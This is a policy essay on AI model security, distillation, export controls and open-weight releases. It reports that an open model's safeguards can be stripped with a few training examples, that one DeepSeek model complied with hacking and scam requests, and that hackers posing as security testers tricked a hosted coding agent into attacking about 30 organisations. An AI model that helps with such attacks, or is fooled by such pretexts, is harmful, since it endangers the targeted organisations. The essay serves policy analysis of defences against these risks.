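Authorised recipients can leak weights too. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on a public forum. Better security at Meta would not have helped once the weights were on other people's computers.

The US government has started to take some responsibility for the problem. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres against foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). Strict security still burdens the developer, because isolated machines and short access lists make a model harder to study and to serve to customers. But a rival that steals the weights erases the developer's lead at once. A developer with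 a six-month lead could lose a few weeks a year to security and still be better off if that prevented one theft.

### Methods that fit in a conversation

A 200-word explanation of a training method takes up about a kilobyte, a billionth of the size of the weights. Limits on outgoing data are useless against a leak that small, and an engineer can memorize the explanation. The people who could leak the method also need it for their work.

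Even SL5 protection for model weights would not stop someone from recording confidential meetings. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device behind a television in a conference room used for confidential technical and strategic meetings. Constantin (2026), in *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, reports that prosecutors charged one of the company's engineers with intercepting conversations or attempting to. The charge is unproven, and prosecutors have not alleged that a foreign government directed him. OpenAI says nobody took weights, source code or customer data.

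Much know-how leaves legally when engineers change jobs. California, where several leading developers are based, does not enforce contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor. Trade-secret law still gives companies some protection. A company can sue someone who takes information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as the company made reasonable efforts to protect it, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges.

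But the law allows anyone to discover the same method independently and employees to take their general skills to a new job. A court would struggle to distinguish an engineer's experience of failed training runs from the former employer's secrets. Proving that someone copied files is much easier.

### The Ding case

Prosecutors had that kind of proof against Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips and the software that coordinates thousands of them during training. While still at Google, Ding founded Zhisuan, a company in China that proposed to train large AI models.

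In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Espionage carries up to 15 years in prison per count, against 10 for theft, but prosecutors must also show that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. He found that Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

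Chhabria then sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four entities connected to its Chinese investor under a 2022 law on significant thefts of trade secrets (Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026)). The order blocks any property they have under American jurisdiction, but this has little effect on a start-up that does no business there.

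More than four years passed between Ding's first upload and his sentence. Because the American lead is less than a year, courts will usually rule long after a stolen method has stopped being new. Prosecution can still deter other engineers, but a sentence of under a year is a weak deterrent if a start-up or rival laboratory offers millions. The espionage charge carries heavier penalties but is hard to prove when the recipient is a private company, as most Chinese AI developers are.

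Newer cases may better show what the law can do. In February 2026, prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing trade secrets from Google and other companies and transferring confidential data to places including Iran, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies*.

### What compartments cost

A company can limit the damage from any one leaker by telling employees only what they need to know. But researchers then repeat each other's failed experiments and miss ideas that would work well together.

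The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced the same choice. General Leslie Groves kept most of its sites from learning about one another's work, but at Los Alamos Robert Oppenheimer insisted that the scientists discuss the whole bomb because he thought this would help them solve problems faster. One of those scientists, Klaus Fuchs, passed the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949. Stricter limits on sharing information might have kept much of the design from Fuchs but would also have slowed the work.

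AI developers have not published measurements of how much compartments slow their research, but the delay formula gives a rough break-even point. If compartments reduce the yearly improvement in the leader's methods from 3-fold to 2.8-fold, the leader loses about two weeks of its lead each year. If they reduce it to 2.5-fold, the leader loses more than five weeks a year. By comparison, keeping the halving method from a rival preserves a little under five months of the lead.

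Light compartments would therefore be worthwhile if they prevented one such leak every few years, but heavy ones probably would not. It makes sense to restrict only the few methods that outsiders would find hardest to rediscover and let researchers discuss everything else.

### How distillation works

A company can distill a stronger model without help from anyone inside its developer. It writes a large set of questions, sends them to the stronger model, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to imitate the rest. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. American companies object when a competitor does it to their models in breach of the terms of use, often through false accounts.

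DeepSeek's 2025 paper on R1 reports a test of how much a model can learn from another model's answers. The researchers took a medium-sized open-weight model from Alibaba and trained one copy by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. They trained another copy on answers written by R1, including its step-by-step reasoning. The copy trained on R1's answers solved 73% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics competition, compared with 47% for the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

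Copying was thus much more effective than learning the skill from scratch, at least for a model of that size, and it took only about 800,000 examples. But the copy started as a capable model, had access to R1's full reasoning, and still did worse than R1, which solved 80%.

A student model can learn from a teacher model only what appears in the answers the student's developer collects. It does not receive the teacher's weights, the training code or the original developer's record of failures. Copied answers also cannot replace the main training run. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), and 30 billion tokens of copied answers would be 0.2% of that. Distillation is most useful in the later stages of training, when a model learns to reason, write software and use tools.

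A company that depends on distillation also has to keep copying as frontier models improve. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has argued that distilled abilities may not hold up as companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The agencies think the Chinese government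 probably knew. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and describe a grey market of resellers that hide who is using a model.

Anthropic gives more precise figures. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, lists how many exchanges with Claude Anthropic attributes to four of the companies: at least 28.8 million for Alibaba, 13 million for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. SCSP warns that nobody has independently verified these figures.

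The alleged Alibaba campaign ran for 45 days through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges per day, no more than a busy but ordinary customer might have. Anthropic could hardly have found the campaign by looking at accounts one at a time.

The agencies list the American models that each company allegedly used and the abilities it sought. They discuss DeepSeek and Moonshot at most length, but for neither do they give logs, counts or comparisons of outputs that an outsider could check. The dates in the DeepSeek entry also conflict. It lists 12 models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but most of them came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not come out until August or September. DeepSeek could have used them for later models,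 but the entry must be at least partly wrong.

Moonshot could have used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as alleged, but the schedule would have been tight. Kratsios made the same accusation in July (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). Because of the Commerce Department's order in June, Fable 5 had been available to the public for less than three weeks before Moonshot released K3. At the rate alleged for Alibaba, Moonshot could have collected roughly 11 million answers in that time. That would be plenty for a final round of training, but Moonshot must have built most of K3 already.

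The government may have better evidence than it has published. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones. A technical analysis of those traces would be more convincing than a list of model names.

China's embassy called an earlier White House accusation, made in April, "pure slander", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*. Beijing has also threatened countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain Chinese models, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). DeepSeek gave a more specific answer to reviewers of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. It said that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though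 the web pages it used to train the underlying model might have contained text generated by those models.

### How much of China's progress comes from copying

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) accepts that Chinese companies commit large-scale fraud but thinks Washington exaggerates what they gain from it. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and treats the work on groups of cooperating AI agents as Moonshot's own. He expects that stopping the fraud would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

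The timing partly supports him. On a combined index of more than 50 tests, SCSP shows the best Chinese model about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023, 3 points behind in January 2025 and 9 points behind in November 2025. The gap was narrowest before the campaigns that the agencies attribute to Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. This is weak evidence, since American companies also made advances in 2025 that could have widened the gap, and SCSP cautions that such data cannot separate original work from copying.

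DeepSeek's own distillation experiment also used more than five times as many examples as the 150,000 exchanges it allegedly had with Claude. But Anthropic's figure excludes anything DeepSeek may have taken from other American models, and a few well-chosen answers can improve a model more than many ordinary ones.

Nobody has measured how much computation distillation saves a company like Moonshot. If it has the same effect as doubling the company's computation, then at the rates used in the earlier examples, stopping it completely would put the follower a little under five months further behind. If the effect is the same as tripling it, the delay would be just over seven months. Any real policy would cause a shorter delay, because none will stop all distillation.

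### Customer checks, hidden reasoning and altered answers

Developers can ask heavy users to prove who they are. This makes fraud harder, but it also drives away customers who value privacy or lack the right documents, and resellers can still hide the real user from the developer. In June, Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality.

AI companies can also look for suspicious activity across many accounts and share what they find with cloud companies and competitors. The White House promised in April to help with this sharing, though Lawfare found its plans underwhelming. Sharing costs little compared with the other remedies and makes it harder for a banned distiller to move to another company.

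The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, so that the copies are worth less. Honest customers could then get worse answers without knowing it. If a service had 25 million accounts, 25,000 of them fraudulent, a detector that caught 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 250,000 honest customers. Altering answers is therefore safe only when the company has strong evidence that a particular account is distilling. Even then, it should exempt recognised safety evaluators, whose long runs of unusual questions can look a lot like distillation.

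Hiding a model's reasoning deprives competitors of the most useful training material. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic introduced a measure in October that stops users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract that reasoning. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for customers to check how a model reached its answer, and for researchers to study whether its reasoning is honest. Competitors can still learn from the final answers, which remain visible. Companies can also buy conversations that other people have had with a model, which Martindale considers much harder to stop than direct copying.

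### Sanctions and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

According to Just Security, technical defences have not changed the incentives of Chinese laboratories. It recommends penalties such as placing the companies on BIS's Entity List, which would require exporters to get a licence before sending them American goods or technology. Zhou notes that, as of mid-October, Washington had not listed any Chinese model developer for distillation. Listing them would add little to the chip controls, which already cover companies headquartered in China.

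Blocking sanctions would do more, because they bar Americans from dealing with a company at all. They would also hurt American software firms that rely on Chinese models, and could provoke the countermeasures Beijing has threatened. The 2022 law used against Ding's company covers theft of trade secrets, so it may not fit distillation, because a developer deliberately sends its model's answers to customers.

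The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April, would have the secretary of state assess which foreign entities are extracting abilities from closed American models. The government would publish a list of "AI Model Extraction Attackers", and the companies on it would become eligible for the Entity List and for blocking sanctions, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill.

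The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously, but it had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen was urging Congress to pass it. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder bipartisan proposal from October, which would have a federal standards agency write guidance on distillation.

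The bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but objects that these terms are private contracts that differ between companies, change often and forbid many activities that pose no security risk. Maldonado would instead penalise deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction, and would protect academic research, open-source development and security testing. Fedasiuk also wants to punish the fraud rather than the technique itself.

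That is the better rule, because investigators can prove false identities more easily than they can prove what a model was trained on. It would not cover some copying, including by a company that buys conversations from willing users. Maldonado also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence behind each listing. The errors in the DeepSeek entry support this, since a company facing sanctions based on that entry could easily begin its case in court by pointing them out.

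## Decide on open-weight releases and prepare for what is already public

Theft and distillation threaten only developers that keep their weights closed. Moonshot, DeepSeek and others publish theirs, so anyone can download them. A government can influence such a release beforehand, but it has much weaker options afterwards.

### Before the release

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for everyone when the Commerce Department's letter arrived in June, but a developer can't switch off weights it has published. If it later discovers a danger, it can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) recommends that developers choose between several degrees of openness after a risk assessment, instead of treating each model as either open or closed.

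The assessment has to cover the model as an attacker would use it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers broke a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20. Britain's AISI found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough. A model's refusal rate on dangerous requests therefore matters little in deciding whether to release its weights. Testers should remove the safeguards first, then give the model hacking tools, many attempts and extra training in the field that worries them.

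Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 left little time for tests. The company published the weights 11 days after it opened hosted access, and four days after AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the results of their hacking tests. Neither government could have stopped a Beijing company from releasing the weights. But a government could require developers under its jurisdiction to wait longer, for example by offering hosted access for 90 days before releasing the weights. Testers would then see how people misused the model while the developer could still withdraw it.

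Reviewers should judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond that of models criminals can already use without supervision. A model that can help criminals should not necessarily be blocked, because they may already have one that is just as good. On ExploitBench, for example, reviewers would compare Kimi K3's 32% with the 24% of the best earlier open model. Closed American models score higher, but they are a poor baseline because their developers can watch users and refuse requests.

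Limiting only the risk that each release adds is also a poor rule. If a regulator allowed each new model to beat the best open one by up to eight points, as Kimi K3 did, six more releases could take open models from 32% to 80% without breaking the rule. That is above the average for the leading American models in July. A fixed limit on ability would prevent this, but it would no longer serve its purpose once a developer outside the government's reach published a model that exceeded it.

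The possibility of a foreign release also affects how long to wait. Suppose an open model would bring 10 units of benefit a month, but has a 5% chance of a hidden danger that would eventually do 1,000 units of harm. Two more months of testing would forgo 20 units of benefit. If the tests always found the danger, they would prevent 50 units of harm on average, and if they found it half the time, they would prevent 25, so waiting is worthwhile in both cases. But if a competitor is going to publish an equally dangerous model within those two months, waiting prevents almost no harm. People who disagree about open releases often disagree about how likely such a release is.

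*Responsibility follows control* argues that a government should block a release only on extraordinary evidence, and only if safeguards in products and rules about their use could not prevent a serious danger in time. The essay accepts that the best argument for restricting weights is that their release cannot be undone. But its standard of evidence is hard to apply to weights, because the most convincing evidence would be actual misuse, which comes after the release.

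In the United States, a compulsory review of weights would also face the First Amendment objections that apply to reviews of papers. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) proposes building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is sensible because a court could otherwise strike down the scheme just when the government needed it.

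### China's proposed controls

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so Beijing's decisions matter more than Washington's for what people can download. Chinese officials had been considering limits for months. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that they had talked with companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. In a speech that month, President Xi Jinping called for open source and then for security and control.

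Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded in August that the Chinese government had not yet decided how to balance the two. He doubted that fear of dissidents would end open releases, because Beijing already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might end them.

On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026). It proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. The change would ban the export of 14 and require companies to get a licence to export the other 26.

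China would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code and restrict exports of AI that helps search for software flaws, according to Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the bans would also cover models trained on sensitive national data and AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure.

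The announcement gives no size limit for models and leaves the technical details to an annex. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the restrictions start at 2 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Officials can check a parameter count easily, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A developer could stay below the limit by training a model with 1.9 trillion parameters for longer, or by distilling a larger model into it.

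Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying that officials will remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for keeping a lead over other countries but less sense for preventing crime, since an old model can be as useful to a criminal as it ever was.

Officials would decide what counts as an export mainly by whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through websites, apps and APIs. A company would need a licence to install such a model on servers abroad, although it could get one automatically for its own cloud. Open-source releases would also get automatic licences, which Xinhua describes as almost immediate. Technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers would need no licence.

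The US letter of 12 June drew the line elsewhere.

| Activity | China's proposal, for a restricted model | US letter on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses the model through a website or app | No licence | Licence |
| A foreign employee uses it at the company's offices at home | Apparently no licence, since nothing leaves China | Licence |
| The company installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Licence | Licence |
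| The company publishes the weights | Automatic licence | Not in question, because Anthropic kept the weights closed |

China's distinction between hosted access and transfer is the better one. A Chinese company that hosts its own model can refuse requests and close accounts, but it loses that control when it hands over the weights. Excluding hosted access does, however, let foreign competitors distil Chinese models, as American companies accuse Chinese companies of doing with theirs.

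The treatment of open releases is odd if the aim is to prevent misuse. A company would need a full licence to install a restricted model for one customer in Malaysia, but could publish the same model worldwide with an automatic one. This makes more sense as industrial policy. Open models spread Chinese technology and win goodwill, as Webster notes, whereas a private transfer may give a foreign company an exclusive advantage. Officials would also learn of each release through the automatic licences, and Beijing could later make approval harder without writing a new law.

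China consulted the public for 30 days, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with the American letter. But the announcement's registration requirement took effect at once. From 16 October, companies must register transfers of the listed technologies before they happen, and must also register transfers already under way. They must give the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The requirement covers sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology under foreign control. The ministry can add other cases by notice, which gives it some of the flexibility that BIS gets from is-informed letters.

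Companies could comply quickly, at least in the first week. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad by 22 October. Its source was a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which had an interest in showing that the rules were not a ban. Public comments closed on 15 November, and registration continues until a revised catalogue takes effect.

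### The fight in Washington over Kimi K3

American officials considered stopping Americans from using Chinese open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry tests and cost much less to use than comparable American models. According to Notebookcheck, Axios reported on 20 July, four days after K3's release, that the administration was weighing restrictions, possibly including the Entity List. By 24 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was defending open models while accusing Moonshot of distillation.

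Uren (2026) wrote that day in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. By mid-October, the administration had not listed any Chinese model developer for distillation.

A court might strike down a ban on using the models, because the main US sanctions law exempts information and a free download could count as information. The US government could more easily forbid American companies from signing contracts with Moonshot, for instance to host Kimi K3 commercially.

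Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter from 25 companies and organisations, also came out on 24 July. It urged policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Signatories included Meta, Microsoft and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A version that Microsoft published in August has far more signatories, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and Amazon and Microsoft rent out such chips. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which open ones undercut.

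The letter mainly argues that competition lowers prices and prevents lock-in when businesses can choose from many models and run them on their own machines. It does not mention China or Kimi K3. Brookings goes further and calls policies that impede American open-weight developers the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. These are good arguments against restricting American open models, but they are weaker against restricting Chinese ones, since a ban on Kimi K3 could bring its American rivals more customers.

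The argument about dependence applies to both Chinese and American AI. A Lawfare article compares Chinese open models to the subsidised telecom equipment China once sold to developing countries, arguing that the free weights attract customers who then buy expensive Chinese technology to go with them. The June order gave foreign customers a reason to worry about depending on America as well. Another Lawfare article notes that Japan's Sakana AI advertised a model as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

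A country that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever either government does, but it can't count on getting the next one. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore consider open-weight models a hedge that is both more capable and more politically exposed than most people assume. They suggest combining these models with negotiated guarantees of access to closed ones.

On **misuse**, a contributor to Just Security cites five CAISI reports on Chinese open models. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. Skilled attackers can remove safeguards anyway, so this difference matters mainly for people who don't know how. The reports also describe security weaknesses in the models, which are a good reason for American hospitals or banks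 to avoid them, but that would not stop criminals from using them.

The joint letter admits that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Both points have some merit. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which Chinese state hackers had posed as security testers to trick its hosted coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, a figure that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. Closed access did not stop the hackers from starting, but it let Anthropic see what they were doing. No developer would have seen the attack if the hackers had used downloaded weights.

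Some writers proposed a middle course. A contributor to Just Security wanted every model, American or Chinese, to pass safety assessments before companies could sell or offer it in the United States. An article in Tech Policy Press made a similar argument and called for a ban on models that fail. The article quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng's objection that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, and compares it to the slogan that gun laws disarm everyone except outlaws. The comparison is imperfect because a gun is a single object that police can seize. Banning failed models from the market could still keep them out of popular products, where most people would otherwise encounter them, but it would do little to stop a criminal with a downloaded copy.

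### What governments can still control after publication

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Published weights are no longer one of these, because US export rules do not apply to published information and copies can spread to many countries within minutes. But anyone who wants to run a large model still needs access to chips, which they can get by buying them, renting them or paying a company that already runs the model.

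Running Kimi K3 for a single user takes a modest amount of hardware. At four bits each, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the weights alone would need ten chips, and in practice an operator would use two servers with eight each. At an illustrative price of $3 per chip per hour, renting both servers would cost about $1,150 a day, which many criminal groups could afford for a week.

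A pair of servers with sixteen H200s reaches only about 2% of the limit in the November rule on overseas data centres, but a state running a thousand such pairs would reach 21 times the limit. Export controls on chips can therefore still restrict how widely a rival uses a published model, which supports Khawam's position with respect to rival states.

Even this depends on enforcement. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group expects Washington to settle somewhere between a deal with China and firm enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power.

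Chip controls don't stop people from running smaller models. Gomes notes that compressed versions run on consumer hardware with free programs such as Ollama, and that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025. He proposes building controls into the chips themselves. A chip could produce a signed record of what it was running, and limit computing for anyone who refused to share that record. An international body similar to the IAEA, which inspects nuclear programs, would oversee the system.

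The proposal would at least apply to the hardware that every user of a large model needs. But chips already in use lack these features, and Chinese manufacturers would have to add them too. The records would also reveal a great deal about lawful customers. Gomes acknowledges the problems with older hardware and civil liberties. His scheme is more a programme for the next decade than a response to Kimi K3.

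Companies that host open models for paying customers are a more practical place to start, because they receive every request. They could filter dangerous requests, keep logs and check the identity of customers who want help with hacking. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that governments should drop ineffective export controls, but also that firms providing access are often best placed to prevent misuse. Many customers would accept such checks, since running a top model at full capacity themselves can require hardware that costs millions of dollars.

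Gomes warns that restrictions can push people towards unsupervised providers. His evidence is mainly about chip smuggling and office workers who use forbidden chatbots, so we can learn little from it about criminals. But the warning is plausible for them too. A host's rules should be light enough that legitimate security researchers don't leave for a host that has no rules.

### Lessons from DNA screening

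Screening synthetic DNA orders still works after knowledge has spread. Anyone can look up the genetic sequences of many dangerous viruses, but most people who want the DNA have to order it from a supplier, who can refuse.

| Question | DNA supplier | Company that rents out chips | Company that hosts an open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it recognise a dangerous request? | Often, because the order contains the sequence | Seldom, because it sees mainly how much computing the customer uses | Often, because it receives the questions and answers |
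| Does the customer have to come back? | Usually, for each new design | No, one rental can serve many purposes | Yes, for every answer |
| How can the customer avoid it? | Find a supplier that doesn't screen, or buy a synthesis machine | Buy chips or use a smaller model | Rent chips and run the model privately |

The table suggests that hosting models is a closer counterpart to selling DNA than renting out chips is. Hosting is still a weaker point of control than DNA sales, because a customer who leaves a host needs only rented servers and some skill to run the model.

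DNA screening also protects against biological misuse of AI, whichever model the attacker has used. The screening software needs regular updates, as Microsoft's test of it showed. Spending money to close gaps in the software and to cover suppliers that do not screen would probably reduce the biological risk from open models more than any attempt to track their users. Hacking has no physical step like ordering DNA where an attacker can be stopped, so the surest way to prevent it is to fix the vulnerabilities in the victim's computers first.

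### The adaptation buffer

Fixing vulnerabilities takes time, and defenders usually have some before a new AI hacking capability spreads. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology introduced the term "adaptation buffer" in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*. The term means the period between when an AI capability first appears in a leading model and when it becomes widely available. The first developer to reach a new capability spends heavily, but the cost then falls for others until almost anyone can have it.

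Toner argues that governments should use this period to prepare society for the capability instead of trying to keep it scarce indefinitely. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 40 in five years. To prevent every such run, a government would have to monitor more people each year, and eventually most companies and universities with a server room.

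AISI's comparison of open and closed models puts the buffer for hacking at roughly four to seven months. Chip controls can extend it, as the delay formula shows. But a longer buffer only delays the same attacks unless defenders use the time to prepare.

The buffer also begins to fail immediately if criminals can misuse the leading model through hosted access, as the Chinese hackers did in 2025. Good safeguards and account checks on closed models therefore help create the buffer. They need to hold only until open models catch up, which is more achievable than holding forever.

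**Early access** lets defenders use a new model to find and fix flaws in their own software, and send out updates, while attackers still have weaker tools. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organisations for cyber defence, and the June executive order allows the US government up to 30 days with a model before its release. If defenders have a five-month buffer after release, those 30 days give them a fifth more time.

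It matters who gets this access. A large bank can repair its own systems, but it relies on software that a few outside developers maintain. Hospitals and small firms seldom have anyone to run a new model, so they depend on suppliers for finished updates. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the attacks seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses, such as old software and default passwords. These organisations can fix those weaknesses now, without access to any AI model.

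AI cyberattacks are already cheap to attempt. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 estimate by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a full attempt by an AI to attack a simulated company network cost about £65. The centre also found that attacks by current models were fairly easy to detect. Better monitoring could therefore help at once, although future models may be harder to detect.

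Defenders can install a software update in hours, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. If a model suddenly made it much easier to design a pandemic virus, a buffer of four to seven months could be too short. Developers would then have a strong case for keeping the weights closed, even if preparation was going well. The same applies if an open model is the first with a dangerous ability, because defenders then have no buffer.

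### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The programming language PHP runs on an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026 its developers had to repair two critical flaws before attackers could exploit them. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models and had reported them. At that point the defenders could prepare a fix before anyone else knew to look for the flaws.

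Then news of the flaw leaked before the fix was ready. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes a widespread fear that attackers using AI would act before the repairs were finished. A rumour about a flaw is useful to an attacker even without technical details, because it reveals which software to search. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

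PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. Within five days, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). A fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, and AI models can speed up that comparison.

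Five days is enough only if website owners install the fix quickly. If owners fix half of the remaining vulnerable sites each day, about 3% are still open to attack after five days. If they fix only a tenth each day, 59% are still open. For ten million vulnerable sites, that leaves roughly 300,000 targets in the first case and almost six million in the second.

The episode involved two periods of very different lengths. Defenders have months before open models match the best closed ones, and during that time they can audit important software with better tools than most criminals have. Once an audit finds a flaw, and especially once word gets out, they may have only days to respond. More early access lengthens the first period but doesn't help with the second, where the outcome depends on keeping reports confidential and on how fast people install updates.

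Governments and AI companies could improve both before the next case. They could put the maintainers of widely used software near the top of the list for early access and pay for their audits, since many are volunteers. Hosting companies could automatically install critical updates on the sites they run. Large organisations could decide in advance which services to shut off during a leak, so they don't have to improvise while waiting for a fix.
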